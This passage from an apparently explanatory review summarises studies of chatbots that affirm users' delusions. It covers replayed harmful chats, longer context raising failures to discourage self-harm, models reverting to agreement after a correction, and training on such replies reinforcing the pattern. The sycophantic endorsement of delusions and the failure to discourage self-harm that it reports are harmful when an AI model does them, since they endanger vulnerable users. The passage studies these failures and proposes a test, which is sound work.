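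Real conversations give a less reassuring picture of newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 harmed users and had each model write the next reply. Of the original replies scored for delusional behaviour, 86.2% showed it. The rate fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4, but only to about 70% with a version of Grok 4.20. The researchers had picked these excerpts because the original replies were bad, so almost any new attempt would look better. GPT-4o's second attempt, at 50.3%, is a fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 still did far better.

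But GPT-5.4 produced more delusional replies, and discouraged violence less often, when the researchers included more of the earlier conversation. In one comparison, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which it failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.2 became more careful. The difference may come from the models or from the test material, since a single escalating script is easier to recognise than months of a real person's conversations.

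A correction may also fail to last. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports small tests from November 2026 in which models correctly criticised delusional claims presented in isolation. In conversation, a reminder to be honest produced some criticism, but models soon went back to agreeing once the simulated user returned to the subject. Luthra suspects that the model's earlier agreement outweighs one correction. That would fit the pattern in the 19 people's logs, though Luthra has not tested this explanation.

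A firm chatbot may still fail to persuade a user. In an example from *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 tells a user that its apparent insight is only pattern matching, and the user takes this directness as further proof that it is conscious. The model maintains its position, but the researchers found it more dismissive than GPT-5.5. They warn that a chatbot that lacks warmth can lose the trust of a person with delusions.

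### From one conversation to the next, and into training

Evidence on memory is limited. *DelusionEval* tested models without memory, and Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect another. One user in the 19 logs asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations, and each time the chatbot resumed its old manner. A memory feature that automatically saved a note about a user's enemies could have the same effect without the user choosing it, but that is an inference from one unusual case.

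These conversations can also feed the slower loop if a company trains on them. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, chatbots sent 19 people 59,822 messages endorsing delusions. A developer who used such replies as training examples would teach the next model to agree. Rewarding long conversations could have a similar effect. Moore and colleagues found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They did not show that conversations with frightened users last longer.

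Training can also work against the feedback loop, as when BlenderBot's developers replaced unsafe replies with better ones. xAI's first statement about Grok's antisemitic posts credited X's millions of users with helping it to "quickly identify and update the model" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts*, 2025).

None of the studies described here tracks whether hostile or fearful conversations enter a training set and change how the next model behaves. A company could test this by training two versions of a model, one with its users' longest spirals of hostility or fear in the training data and one without, and giving each to a random group of willing users under close supervision. If the first version began agreeing with people's fears after fewer messages than the second, the spirals in earlier conversations would have changed the model's behaviour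 through retraining.
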